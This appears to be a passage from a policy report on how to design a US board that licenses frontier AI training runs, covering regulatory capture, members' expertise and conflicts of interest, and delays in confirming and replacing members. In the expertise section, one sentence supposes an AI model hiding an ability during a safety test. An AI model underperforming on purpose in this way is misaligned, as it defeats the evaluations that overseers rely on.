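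The evidence that the hope of a later industry job changes regulators' decisions is weaker than the suspicion that it does. Researchers have most closely studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose enforcement lawyers often leave to represent the kind of firms they used to pursue. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the results as inconclusive. One possible reason is that being tough on companies can also help a regulator's career. A board member who finds the flaws in other companies' safety cases would be a valuable hire for a company preparing its own.

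Cox and Thomas look instead at the people who lead the SEC's main divisions and set the staff's agenda. They found that the staff's daily work is highly collaborative and reviewed by several levels of officials, so a single lawyer presumably has little room to favour a future employer. Board members have more room, because nobody reviews a member's vote before it counts and three votes are always enough to grant a licence. This makes members a more likely target than staff, but it does not show how often they would give in.

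Existing federal rules leave most of the problem unaddressed. SLCC Pressbooks' *Revolving Doors and Corporate Capture of Federal Agencies* explains that former officials may never switch sides in a particular matter on which they worked personally and substantially, and that senior officials may not lobby their former agency for a year after leaving. Neither rule forbids taking a job with a regulated developer, so a member could approve a training run in June and start work for the developer in July, as long as other employees handled its dealings with the board.

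The law could close that gap with a cooling-off period that bars members of the example board from working for any licensed developer for two years after they leave. The ban should cover consulting fees and promises of future shares as well as salaries. An AI researcher who spends two years away from the largest models loses much of her value to an employer, so the ban is a stronger deterrent for her than for a lawyer, but it also gives good candidates a stronger reason to refuse the seat. Congress could soften this by paying former members part of their salary until the ban ends.

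### A shared outlook

Members can also favour an industry because they see its problems as its companies do. Scholars call this cultural capture, and the Tobin Project book suggests that it can make explicit deals unnecessary. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that capture often arises without corruption, through ordinary contact between regulators and companies, especially in complex technical fields.

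A disputed case at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how this might happen. In 2001, NRC staff let the operator of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio delay inspecting the reactor vessel's nozzles by about six weeks. After the plant shut down in early 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the vessel's steel lid. ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* reports that the agency's inspector general concluded the staff had agreed to the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost the operator. The NRC's chairman sharply criticised the inspector general's report.

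If the inspector general was right, sympathy for the company's finances led the regulator's staff to delay a safety check, which no rule about commissioners would have prevented. An AI board's staff would face the same temptation each time a developer explained what a week of idle chips costs.

A ban on shareholdings has little effect on a member's outlook, and a cooling-off period before appointment can't undo the influence of ten years at one company. Mixing members' backgrounds is more likely to counter that influence. Congress could cap members from developers at two of the five, much as it limits recent credit union employees on the National Credit Union Administration's board. The other three would at least ask why a test that every company uses is a good one.

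### Dependence on the developers' information

A regulator has to know how an industry works and what it can do, and Barkow notes that the companies often control that knowledge. AI developers train their models, design many of the tests and decide which results go into the safety case. Ball thinks regulators in this position find it hard not to defer to the companies' expertise.

Expert members would reduce the problem, since they would know which tests were missing and which results looked too good, but they couldn't examine evidence the developer had not handed over. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore give her board the same access to data centres, information and personnel as contractors on the site. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* gives every member of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), which oversees the Energy Department's weapons plants,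 full access to all information about the board's work. Without such a clause, a chair could keep awkward findings from colleagues who might vote against a licence.

Five members can't rerun a developer's tests, so they depend heavily on staff. Ball lists fixed government pay scales and slow hiring as obstacles to recruiting, but concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, recruited able people. He is more worried about money. Congress has not properly funded the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties often support its work.

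Companies can also wear a regulator down, because they have the money to monitor everything it does and challenge each decision that hurts them. Barkow argues that agencies may cooperate with companies to stay out of court. Better-qualified members might write refusals that courts would uphold, but they would also need a legal budget large enough to defend those refusals.

### Pressure through elected politicians

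Barkow's main argument is that protecting an agency from the president does not protect it from the industry, because companies can apply the same pressure through Congress or other agencies. The SEC generally acted independently of the White House. But Arthur Levitt, who chaired it from 1993 to 2001, later said members of Congress constantly threatened to cut its budget if it regulated aggressively, including when it tried to make rules on auditor independence.

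She recommends protections that lawyers had largely overlooked, such as a separate source of funding, required qualifications, limits on later employment and a formal role for public advocates. Her test cases were the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the then-new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A review of her article in Jotwell, an online law journal, describes the commission as notoriously ineffective despite the traditional protections, and expresses more hope for the bureau, which had several of the newer ones. *Designing Agency Independence* (Metzger 2011) called the reforms that created the bureau an unusual chance to test such theories in practice. In February 2025, the acting director President Trump had just put in charge of the bureau ordered its staff to stop most of their work. Separate funding may protect a regulator from Congress's budget threats, but it does not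 prevent the regulator's own head from halting its work.

The most relevant study of political pressure is Gordon and Hafer's *Flexing Muscle* (2005), which examines the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It starts from the idea that a company's political spending shows regulators how hard the company would fight an unwelcome decision. Their mathematical model predicts that large donors will comply less with the rules than small donors and yet be monitored less, and that companies with problems the public can see will cut their political spending. Gordon and Hafer tested the model on inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants and the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They report strong evidence for the first prediction and qualified support for the second.

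The large donors complied less, so plant safety does not justify their lighter inspection. But the companies chose how much to spend, and some other difference between large and small donors might explain both the weaker compliance and the lighter inspection. Researchers also disagree about whether political giving works. *Power Play*, a paper on electric utilities, describes the dispute between critics who think donations buy favourable policy and sceptics who think companies gain nothing from them.

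The NRC's commissioners had fixed terms and a party limit, and were then thought to be protected from dismissal. These safeguards don't stop a company from signalling that it has allies in Congress, and an expertise test or a ban on shareholdings wouldn't either.

Choosing experienced members and limiting reappointment may reduce the incentive to recruit those friends. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* examines donations to state politicians by American electric utilities between 1999 and 2010. When organised opponents became more active in regulatory hearings, the companies gave more, and the increase was larger when the regulators were less experienced or closer to reappointment. The companies apparently expected politicians to influence such regulators more easily. The study measures donations, so it can't show whether the regulators gave way. DNFSB members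 can't serve a third term, and may serve a second only if the Senate confirmed them more than two years into their first.

### What counts as expertise in AI risk

The DNFSB's statute requires members to have a good reputation in nuclear safety and "demonstrated competence and knowledge" relevant to investigation and oversight. The president and the Senate decide whether a nominee qualifies, which is manageable in nuclear safety because specialists largely agree on who the experts are.

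AI has no such agreement. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a record of machine-learning publications as proof that someone can judge catastrophic risk. In informal polling at NeurIPS, the field's leading annual conference, many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence". In a survey of 111 AI experts, most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. Someone who excels at making image recognition more efficient may not know how a model could hide an ability during a safety test.

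The same survey makes her alternative harder to defend as neutral. Experts who knew the concepts were much more likely to see AI as dangerous, though they may have read about the subject because they were already worried. A board whose members all passed a test of familiarity with catastrophic risk would probably be more cautious than the profession as a whole, and developers would say that Congress had decided the votes in advance. Recruiting from another group would not solve this. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that published machine-learning researchers give lower estimates of the risk than safety specialists do, and that researchers at the leading developers expect AGI much sooner than academics do.

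A fairer test would be what candidates have done. Someone who has found a serious flaw in a published safety evaluation has shown the relevant skill, whatever she thinks about the chance of disaster. So has an engineer who spent years testing whether weapons systems behave as their makers claim. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for such people in the Defense Department's research and testing agencies. She also suggests the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and independent groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. Even the independent groups can have ties to developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both commissioned METR to evaluate their models.

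Hastings-Woodhouse wants the experts to be full members with binding votes. She contrasts her board with the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on nuclear energy in 1945. Four physicists advised that committee without being members, and it could ignore their advice.

Expertise settles only part of a licensing decision, though. A 1983 report by the National Research Council, which she cites in another context, separated the assessment of a risk from the value judgements involved in managing it. A specialist can estimate that a training run has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but has no special authority on whether the public should accept that chance. If three of the five members had to have technical expertise, at least one of them would take part in every decision, because the quorum is three, and two seats would be left for people with other experience of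 public risk.

### Lists of candidates

A nomination list lets an outside body check candidates' expertise before politicians choose among them. Congress added the National Academy of Sciences' list to the statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in December 2019, more than 30 years after creating the board. The president may ignore the list because its purpose is only "to assist" him. Having a list also doesn't require a president to nominate anyone, and the DNFSB's *Press Releases* include a February 2025 notice about the board's quorum.

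The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* section sets a stricter rule. The president must choose that board's 11 members from the Academy's nominees, and the Academy must name at least two people for each vacancy. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024), the members serve part-time and do not need Senate confirmation. The waste board only gives advice, but a binding list for a board that grants licences would face the same constitutional objection as party limits.

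The wording of the waste board's statute would also work badly for AI. The Academy must select people eminent in science or engineering, "solely on the basis of established records of distinguished service". In a young field, a committee following that instruction would tend to pick senior academics with long publication lists, which is the mistake Hastings-Woodhouse describes. An AI law should tell the Academy to look for experience in testing AI systems and judging evidence about their safety.

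### The case for members from the industry

People who have built frontier models know where a safety case is likely to be weak. They have seen colleagues decide which test results to report and how deadlines affect that decision. A board without such members would rely more on developers' explanations, so a strict ban on industry experience could reduce capture through personal ties but increase capture through this reliance. Appointing a developer's employee to the board may even reduce that company's influence, because the company loses an expert and the board becomes better able to write its own rules.

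The DNFSB has relied on people with close ties to its field. Its statute bars members from being employees of the Energy Department or its contractors, or having a significant financial relationship with them, but the membership rules require no cooling-off period before appointment. Bruce Hamilton had run a nuclear fuel procurement company before he joined the board, and Lisa Vickers was working for the department's nuclear security agency when President Trump chose her, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Intent to Nominate Personnel to Key Administration Posts*. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023) reports that Patricia Lee was a manager at one of the department's laboratories while awaiting confirmation. William White, a 2024 nominee, had been chief of staff at the nuclear security agency but had also spent 13 years on the board's technical staff,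 according to the DNFSB (2024).

A two-year cooling-off period before appointment would have kept Vickers and Lee off the board at that point. The country has trained nuclear engineers since the 1940s, yet this board's members still come largely from the department the board oversees and the surrounding industry, and a board for AI would have far fewer people to choose from.

### How the rules shrink the field

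Suppose 300 technical specialists in AI would join the example board at a government salary. All the numbers in this example are invented. One seat is open, and three of the other four members are Democrats.

| Rule | Candidates it removes | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Willing technical specialists | – | 300 |
| Can judge evidence about catastrophic risk | 220 | 80 |
| Hold no shares in a developer, or would sell them | 20 | 60 |
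| No job or funding from a developer in the past two years | 28 | 32 |
| Would accept a two-year ban on such jobs after leaving | 8 | 24 |
| Not a Democrat, because of the party limit | 15 | 9 |

Nine candidates are enough to fill one seat. But the president will also want someone who shares his views, and the Senate has to confirm the nominee, so the choice may be between two or three people. The board needs at least one new member a year.

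The table attributes a large loss of candidates to the ban on shareholdings, but the size of that loss depends on the order in which the rules are applied. Suppose that 18 of the 20 people who refuse to sell their shares have also worked for a developer in the past two years. If the law applied the cooling-off period first, it would remove those 18, and the ban on shareholdings would remove only two more. Once Congress has decided on a cooling-off period, the ban therefore excludes few additional candidates, and it removes the most direct conflict of interest. It should allow broad index funds, since nearly everyone with a pension owns a little of the large technology companies. It also needs a procedure for shares in private companies, which their owners often can't sell when they choose.

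The cooling-off period before appointment removes 28 candidates, more than either of the other two rules on ties. Suppose 10 of them never worked for a developer and only received a research grant or a fee for testing a model. Congress could let them serve but require them to recuse themselves for two years from decisions about the company that paid them. This would raise the number left at that stage from 32 to 42. Recusal works less well for former employees of the largest developers, who would have to miss many of the most important votes. If three of the five members had worked for the same applicant, the board could not reach a quorum on that applicant's licence.

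The expertise test excludes far more people than all the other rules combined. Fellowships and training in safety evaluation would therefore expand the pool of candidates more than loosening the conflict-of-interest rules would, although they would take several years to have an effect.

### Influence from other groups

Groups other than the applicants can also gain lasting influence over the board, and the public loses just as much if board members serve those groups.

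A board member who holds shares in one developer gains when the board delays another, so the ban on shareholdings has to cover every developer, not only the applicant. Established companies may also welcome a standard that is too expensive for newcomers to meet. Ball observes that the technology industry has seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. However, it has seldom had a licensing board to lobby. Rivalry helps the board because competitors will point out weaknesses in each other's safety cases, but it won't help when all the developers want the same thing, such as a lower standard of proof.

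Ball is more concerned about professions that AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could press a central regulator to slow AI down or to require a licensed human to review its work. He prefers a voluntary system in which competing private bodies certify developers, who then get protection from some lawsuits. For a public board, the best defence is a narrow remit, because members who may rule only on the technical safety of a training run have no power to protect the legal profession, whoever appointed them.

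Ties to safety campaign groups are harder to handle, because many specialists in catastrophic risk have worked for non-profits whose donors want stricter rules. Equal treatment would suggest a cooling-off period for them too. In the invented example, 24 candidates remain before the party limit is applied. If 16 of them had taken money from such groups in the past two years, only eight would be left. These ties are less dangerous than ties to developers, since a campaign group does not earn billions of dollars from a vote. A more proportionate rule would require full disclosure, and recusal when a member's former employer has campaigned against the licence in question.

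Conflict rules affect the White House least. Barkow points out that companies can ask the president to restrain a regulator, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* he can do this by dismissing its members. Congress could require members to publish every contact from the White House or Congress about a pending application, with exceptions for classified matters. The president could still contact members, but a member who changed her vote afterwards would have to explain the change publicly.

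## Vacancies and delays in filling seats

Strict rules on expertise and outside ties leave few candidates for each seat, so finding a new member can take a long time, and the seat is vacant until one arrives. The example board risks a vacancy every summer because a member leaves on 30 June whether or not the Senate has confirmed a successor.

If each seat is empty for nine months of every five-year term, or 15 per cent of the time, the five-member board is short 0.75 of a member on average. One term ends each June, so the board would have four members from July to March and all five only from April to June. If 22 per cent of terms also end early, as on the state utility commissions, the board has about 1.22 openings a year and is short 0.92 of a member on average.

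### From an empty seat to a new member

The search starts in the White House personnel office. The chosen candidate fills in long financial and personal forms, ethics officials look for conflicts of interest, and the FBI investigates the candidate's background. Members of an AI board would also need a security clearance, because a safety case might draw on classified intelligence about attempts to steal model weights. Investigators ask about foreign relatives and contacts, which many AI researchers have. All of this normally happens before the president sends the Senate a formal nomination.

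A Senate committee examines the nominee, and its chair decides whether and when to hold a hearing and a vote. If the committee approves, the nomination goes to the full Senate, where a single senator can delay it, according to OPB's *Senate Republicans turn to ‘nuclear option’ to speed confirmation of Trump nominees* (2025). Nominations still pending at the end of a session go back to the president unless every senator agrees to keep them. The president can send the same name again, but the seat stays empty in the meantime, according to Good Authority's *The Biden administration still has a lot of vacant positions*.

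Senators rarely reject a nominee outright. In *Advice and consent*, McCarty and Razaghian (1999) studied more than 3,500 nominations to executive branch posts between 1885 and 1996. Only four of those nominees failed to win confirmation and presidents withdrew another 55, according to *Longer You Wait The Longer It Takes* (2021). Opponents usually delay instead, which the Senate's procedures make easy. McCarty and Razaghian found that nominees waited longer when the party opposing the president controlled the Senate.

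Ba, Schneider and Sullivan (2020), in *The Longer You Wait The Longer It Takes*, analysed the time a nomination spends in the executive branch separately from its time in the Senate. They found that polarisation between the parties lengthened the Senate stage, and that senators also held up nominees to gain leverage in unrelated policy disputes. A dispute unrelated to AI, such as one over farm subsidies, might therefore delay a nominee to an AI board for months.

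### How long confirmation takes

According to Good Authority, successful nominees waited an average of 56 days for confirmation under President Reagan, 112 under President Obama and 117 in President Trump's first term. OPB cites a steeper rise, from 49 days to 193 over six administrations. The two counts probably cover different posts and periods, but the wait at least doubled in both. If confirmation takes 193 days, a little over six months, and the president takes nearly three months to choose and vet a candidate, the seat will be empty for about nine months.

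Some posts take much longer to fill. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Persistently Vacant* (2024) examines 83 posts that stood empty for years. President Biden's successful nominees for these posts waited an average of 248 days from first nomination to confirmation. About 27 per cent of the posts for which he nominated someone never got a confirmed appointee, compared with 35 per cent under Trump.

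The best-known estimate, from O'Connell's *Vacant Offices* (2009), is that 25 per cent of key Senate-confirmed posts were empty between 1977 and 2005, as reported in Piper and Lewis's *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (2022). A later primer from the Center for Effective Government puts the share at roughly 20 per cent across several earlier periods. These figures mostly describe posts held by a single official and count a post as vacant even when an acting official is doing the job. A board has no acting members, so an empty seat means one vote fewer.

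Much of this delay is avoidable on a board with staggered terms, because everyone knows years ahead when a seat will open. If a term ends on 30 June and the Senate takes 193 days, it needs to receive the nomination by 19 December to fill the seat on time. A president who takes office on 20 January can't meet that deadline in the first year. If choosing and vetting a nominee took 81 days and the Senate took another 193, the new member would arrive in late October, after the seat had been empty for nearly four months. It may take even longer, since the nominee would compete for attention with hundreds of others. Biden had filled 350 of 799 key posts after 16 months in office (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*).

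### The Senate's 2025 rule change

In September 2025 the Senate's Republican majority made it possible to confirm many nominees in a single vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) explains that senators could previously consider nominees as a group only if nobody objected. Now a simple majority can pass a resolution listing the nominees and then confirm them together. Without an agreement to go faster, the two stages need four procedural votes and can take ten days or more. The first package contained 48 nominees, but a package can include hundreds.

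Seats on a licensing board would qualify for the new procedure, which excludes only most judges and 21 of the most senior executive posts. But nominees usually have to get through committee before the final floor vote. Brookings' *Will the new Senate rule make it easier for presidents to confirm* (2025) concludes that the change speeds up only that vote. If the change saved a month, the average shortfall on the example board would drop from 0.75 of a seat to 0.67. Leaders might also hold a nominee back until they had enough others for a package.

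Senators continued to dispute routine nominees after the rule change. The Senate Republican Leader (2026) reported that the Senate confirmed no civilian nominees by voice vote in Trump's second term until 16 July 2026, when it confirmed five.

### Accidental and deliberate vacancies

A seat may be empty because the FBI is still checking a candidate, or because a politician prefers to leave it empty. More investigators or floor time would help with the first kind of vacancy but not the second.

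Kinane (2021) argues in *Control without Confirmation* that presidents sometimes deliberately leave posts without a nominee. A president has a reason to fill a post if he or she wants the agency to do more, but may be content to leave it empty if the aim is for the agency to do less. Her study covers posts in the executive departments, where the president can also appoint a temporary official. The president lacks that option on a board but can still gain from an empty seat, especially if it would otherwise go to an opponent.

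A president can treat seats on the same board differently. At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, three of the five seats were empty in late 2026.

| Departing member | Party | Left | First nomination by Trump for the seat | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaime Lizárraga | Democrat | January 2025 | None by 1 December 2026 | More than 22 months |
| Caroline Crenshaw | Democrat | January 2026 | 12 November 2026 | About 10 months |
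| Hester Peirce | Republican | October 2026 | 12 November 2026 | About 1 month |

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had even fewer members, with only its chair in office, according to The Legal 500's *Trump's New Bipartisan SEC And CFTC Nominees* (2026). Together the two agencies had three members for ten seats. Vacancies were also common before Trump returned to office. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks 40 agencies, counted 28 vacant seats in September 2024 and another 38 whose terms had expired.

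In June, Senate Democrats (2026) accused the White House of refusing to discuss Democratic candidates and of planning to leave most of the seats open indefinitely. In July the White House replied that Democrats had obstructed every civilian nominee, according to The Block's *White House defends Trump's regulatory appointments*. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the White House also said it had asked Democrats for names for the SEC and received none.

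Trump finally nominated two Democrats nine days after their party won control of Congress. Lawmakers who wanted the CFTC to oversee digital assets had also been pressing for more commissioners. His reasons for waiting were probably political, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. A shortage of qualified Democrats can't easily explain the delay, because one nominee had already been a CFTC commissioner and the other was a lawyer at the agency.

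Senators can also keep a seat empty. Biden nominated Crenshaw for a second term in 2024, but the Senate Banking Committee scheduled two votes on her and cancelled both, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Left Without Democratic Commissioners After Crenshaw's Departure*. She had criticized the cryptocurrency industry, and its supporters sent senators more than 100,000 emails opposing her, according to The Daily Upside's *Caroline Crenshaw's SEC Exit Leaves Behind an All-Republican Commission*. The SEC's rules let her stay on for a while after her term ended, but a member in her position on the example board would have had to leave at the end of June 2024.

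An AI board would be an attractive target for senators who obstruct nominations. LSE Blogs' *Why US Senators obstruct some executive agency nominations over others* reports that they concentrate their obstruction on posts that matter for policy but get little public attention. Few voters could name a member of a licensing board, yet one member's vote could decide whether a developer may start a training run worth billions of dollars.

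### Pairing nominees from two parties

Senators still sometimes move nominees from the two parties together, as they did for the FCC from the late 1990s. On 1 December 2026, the Banking Committee advanced the two SEC nominees, the Republican Steven Levine and the Democrat Kristin Johnson, in one 24–0 vote, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Senate Banking Committee Advances SEC Nominees Kristin Johnson and Steven Levine*. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed Levine but supported the joint vote after Republicans assured her that Johnson would win confirmation.

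Pairing nominees from the two parties lets each side hold up the other's nominee until its own can be confirmed, so pairing can fill a minority seat that would otherwise stay empty. It also makes both nominees wait for the slower one. If vetting and hearings take three, six or nine months with equal probability, a single nominee is ready after six months on average, and a pair after 7.3. The example board has only one scheduled opening a year, so its nominee might have to wait to be paired with a nominee to another agency, or even until the board's next opening the following June.

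The 2025 procedure weakens these bargains because it lets the Senate majority confirm a batch of its own nominees without the other party's agreement. It doesn't help a president whose opponents control the Senate. If the old Congress ended in January 2027 without a vote on Levine and Johnson, their nominations would return to Trump, and Democrats would decide whether Levine got another hearing.

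A vacancy also shortens the term of the person who fills it. The five-year term for Johnson's seat runs from June 2024 to June 2029, so if she arrived in January 2027 she would have less than two and a half years left. Each term on the example board also runs on fixed dates, so a long-empty seat would be harder to fill.

### Research on agency performance

Piper and Lewis tested whether agencies perform worse without a confirmed head. In a 2020 survey, senior federal officials rated their own agency's performance from 1 to 5. Piper and Lewis compared the average ratings of 77 agencies with the number of months each had lacked a confirmed head since January 2017. A 12-month vacancy was associated with a rating 0.07 to 0.13 points lower. Agencies that had lacked a confirmed head for the whole period, almost three and a half years, scored up to one standard deviation lower.

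People may rate their own agency too generously, so Richardson and colleagues used the same survey's ratings by officials who worked elsewhere in government. Their estimated scores for 142 agencies ranged from −1.96 to 1.41, and a 12-month vacancy was associated with a drop of 0.14 to 0.17 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. In a version of their model that lets the effect change over time, most of the harm comes in the early months. The first year without a confirmed leader is estimated to lower the score by about 0.3 points and the third by less than 0.1, perhaps because staff stop waiting and treat the stand-in as their leader.

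Neither study can show that the vacancies caused the poor ratings. A president who leaves an agency without a head may also deny it money or support. Both teams controlled for the skill of each agency's staff before 2017 and for Trump's campaign priorities, but Piper and Lewis calculate that a fairly weak unmeasured factor could make their result statistically insignificant. Only 9 per cent of the officials contacted completed the survey.

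For an AI board, the bigger limitation is that both studies are mainly about agencies with one head. Only about 14 of Piper and Lewis's agencies were independent commissions, and at those they counted only the months without a confirmed chair, not vacancies among ordinary members. They also attribute the harm partly to acting officials, who expect to leave soon and so avoid long projects. A board with four members and a confirmed chair doesn't have that problem. The studies therefore support filling the chair's post quickly, but they provide little evidence about the harm from losing a fifth member.

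### Whether vacancies increase capture

According to one argument, vacancies lead to capture because a board with fewer members has less expertise and publishes fewer dissents. It then relies more on its staff and on what applicants tell it, so firms get easier decisions.

The loss of dissent is the best-supported step. Crenshaw dissented in early 2024 when the SEC approved funds that hold Bitcoin, and in December 2025 she warned that tokens representing shares were far from exact copies of them. By September 2026 both Democratic seats were empty, so no Democrat could dissent when the SEC introduced a five-year exemption for venues that trade such tokens. The three Republican votes would probably have passed the exemption anyway, but Congress and the courts lost an expert account of its possible flaws.

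A vacancy can cost the board expertise it needs to find flaws in a safety case. If each member independently has, as a guess, a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, five members will catch it 83 per cent of the time, four 76 per cent and three 66 per cent. An empty seat matters less if members share the same blind spots, and more if the person who left was the only one who understood the test in question.

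There is much less evidence that a smaller board relies more on the firms for information. The vacancy studies did not measure where agencies got their information. Members with more cases each would have less time to question a developer's claims, so greater reliance on firms is plausible, but members might rely on the board's own staff instead. That could even be an improvement. Piper and Lewis cite research finding that programmes run by career officials performed better than comparable ones run by political appointees.

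Whether firms gain from a vacancy depends on whose seat is empty. The campaign against Crenshaw suggests that the cryptocurrency industry expected to benefit from her absence. But a firm that needs permission may lose. Suppose three members of the example board tend to approve training runs and two tend to refuse them. If a member who tends to refuse leaves, the majority for approval grows from 3–2 to 3–1. The departure of a member who tends to approve would instead split the votes 2–2, and the developer's chips may sit idle. Further departures could leave the board without a quorum.

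Developers also differ in whether they benefit from vacancies. One that already has a licence for its current run may welcome a board with too few members to consider a rival's application, while a newcomer needs a working board. The danger of capture is greatest when developers can help to block a particular sceptic, as Crenshaw's opponents did, and leave the rest of the board able to approve licences.

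### Whether vacancies disrupt continuity

A board can still make rules while it has vacancies. Bloomberg Law's *US Energy Commissions Confront Big Agendas With Empty Seats* (2024) reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) were both working on major rules in early 2024 while short of members. FERC finished an important rule on planning power lines in May 2024, with three of its five seats filled. The NRC's empty seat had belonged to Jeff Baran, whose term ended in June 2023 before the Senate had voted on his renomination. His successor, Matthew Marzano, arrived in January 2025, after the seat had been empty for about 18 months, or 30 per cent of a term.

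Long-term plans may suffer more than current business. In Piper and Lewis's survey, officials were less likely to say their agency was investing in its future the longer it had lacked a confirmed head. An AI board has to plan ahead because a new method of testing models can take longer to develop than a licence application takes to decide. Again, though, the finding concerns vacancies at the head of an agency, not among a board's members.

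Vacancies can also make policy change more abruptly. With a nine-month delay, the seat that opens on 30 June 2028 would stay empty until about the end of March 2029. By then a new president would have taken office and could withdraw the old nominee. If the departed member was one of three from the opposing party, the remaining four would be evenly divided, and a single confirmation would give the new president's party a majority. Without the delay, that party would have to wait for a majority until at least the end of June 2029. Senators who expect their party to win the White House therefore have a good reason to block nominees in an election year, and developers' licence conditions may change sooner than the schedule of terms suggests.

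The evidence that staff leave because of vacancies is indirect. In Piper and Lewis's survey, satisfaction with an agency was lower the longer its top post had been vacant, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale after two years. They did not track resignations. Still, an AI board's specialists could earn far more at a developer, and a year of deadlock would give them another reason to leave.

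### A law that takes effect before its board exists

A new board begins with every seat empty, and filling them can take years. In August 2007 Congress turned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes for their effects on privacy, from a board inside the White House into an independent agency with five Senate-confirmed members. The old members' terms ended in January 2008. The Senate did not confirm President Bush's nominees, and President Obama did not put forward a full slate until December 2011. The Senate confirmed four members in August 2012, five years after the law was signed, and the chair in May 2013.

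In July 2008, without waiting for the board's seats to be filled, Congress gave the intelligence agencies broad powers to collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The board did not publish its report on that programme until July 2014. The delay also reduced the members' time in office, because their terms were counted from January 2008. Patricia Wald had less than six months left in her first term when the Senate confirmed her.

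The privacy board only gives advice, so nobody needed its permission to act. A licensing law would have to settle what developers may do until its board is working. If the licence requirement starts on a fixed date and the board has no members, the default rule determines whether new training runs stop or go ahead unexamined. If the requirement starts only when the board has a quorum, a president who opposes licensing can postpone it by nominating nobody. At the privacy board's pace, a licensing law passed in early 2029 would have no working board until 2034.

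Congress could reduce the problem by separating the duties that need a vote from those that don't. The law could require developers, from a fixed date, to report covered runs, preserve their test results and admit inspectors, and could put a named official in charge until the board is ready. That official could also grant provisional licences under conditions set in the law. The members' terms should start only on the first 30 June after three of them have taken office, which would keep the end dates a year apart without using up part of anyone's term during the wait.

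A president who finds the official easier to control than a board might leave the seats empty. Provisional licences should therefore expire after a year, and the official should not be able to renew them. Developers that want to keep training would then have their own reason to press the president and the Senate for a working board.

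## Members who stay on after their terms expire

The example board loses a member every 30 June because its law requires members to leave when their terms end. Many statutes instead let a member stay on as a "holdover" until a successor arrives. The Congressional Research Service's *Appointment and Confirmation of Executive Branch Leadership* describes these provisions as particularly common on regulatory boards.

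A holdover keeps the full powers of the office but does not begin a new term, which requires reappointment through another nomination and Senate vote. In 2025, President Trump nominated David Wright, the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for another term, but the Senate had not voted by the time Wright's existing term ended on 30 June. The NRC has no holdover rule, so Wright had to leave. He returned about a month later, after the Senate confirmed him.

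### Acting members and recess appointments

When the top post in a government department is vacant, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 usually lets the president name an acting official. The Act does not provide acting members for most boards, because *5 USC 3349c* excludes the members of any multi-member body that "governs an independent establishment or Government corporation". Under *5 U.S.C. § 3349b*, the Act does not affect holdover rules in other statutes, which let members stay on after their terms expire. An "acting chair" at one of these agencies is normally a sitting member who leads it temporarily, without an extra vote.

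Whether the Federal Vacancies Reform Act excludes the board's members could depend on where Congress puts the board. The Act's general exclusion might not cover an AI board inside the Commerce Department, so a president might fill its empty seats with acting members whom the Senate had never approved for the job. Congress could prevent this by naming the board in the Act, as it did with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which is part of the Department of Energy.

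Presidents may also claim a power to appoint acting members outside the Vacancies Act. In 2025, the Trump administration removed the directors of the Inter-American Foundation, which funds community projects in Latin America and the Caribbean, and named Peter Marocco as an acting board member. As Lawfare points out, the Act does not apply to the foundation. In April 2025, a federal judge ruled that the appointment was probably unlawful.

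The Constitution also lets the president fill a vacancy without the Senate's consent while the Senate is in recess, and the appointee serves until the end of the Senate's next session. President Obama used this power in January 2012 to put three members on the National Labor Relations Board during a three-day gap between brief Senate meetings. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held the appointments invalid. It allowed recess appointments during breaks within a session as well as between sessions, and to seats that were already empty when the break began. But it presumed that a recess of less than ten days is too short, and it accepted that the Senate is in session when the Senate says so, provided it can do business.

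A Senate that meets every three days can therefore block recess appointments. Neither Trump in his first term nor Biden made one. Recess appointments also fill seats only temporarily. The Federal Election Commission had just two of its six members for the first half of 2008, after several recess appointments had expired (Garrett 2025, *Federal Election Commission*).

### How existing laws differ

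| Board | Term | How long a member may stay after the term ends | Section of the US Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 5 years | Not at all | 42 U.S.C. § 5841 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 7 years | Up to one year | 15 U.S.C. § 2053 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 5 years | Until the end of the next session of Congress | 15 U.S.C. § 78d |
| Federal Trade Commission | 7 years | Until a successor takes office | 15 U.S.C. § 41 |
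| Federal Election Commission | 6 years | Until a successor takes office | 52 U.S.C. § 30106 |

At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), how long a member can stay on depends on when in a session of Congress the term ends. Caroline Crenshaw's term ended in June 2024, midway through a session, so she could stay until the next session ended in January 2026, about 19 months later. If her term had ended in December 2024, she could have stayed for only about 13 months.

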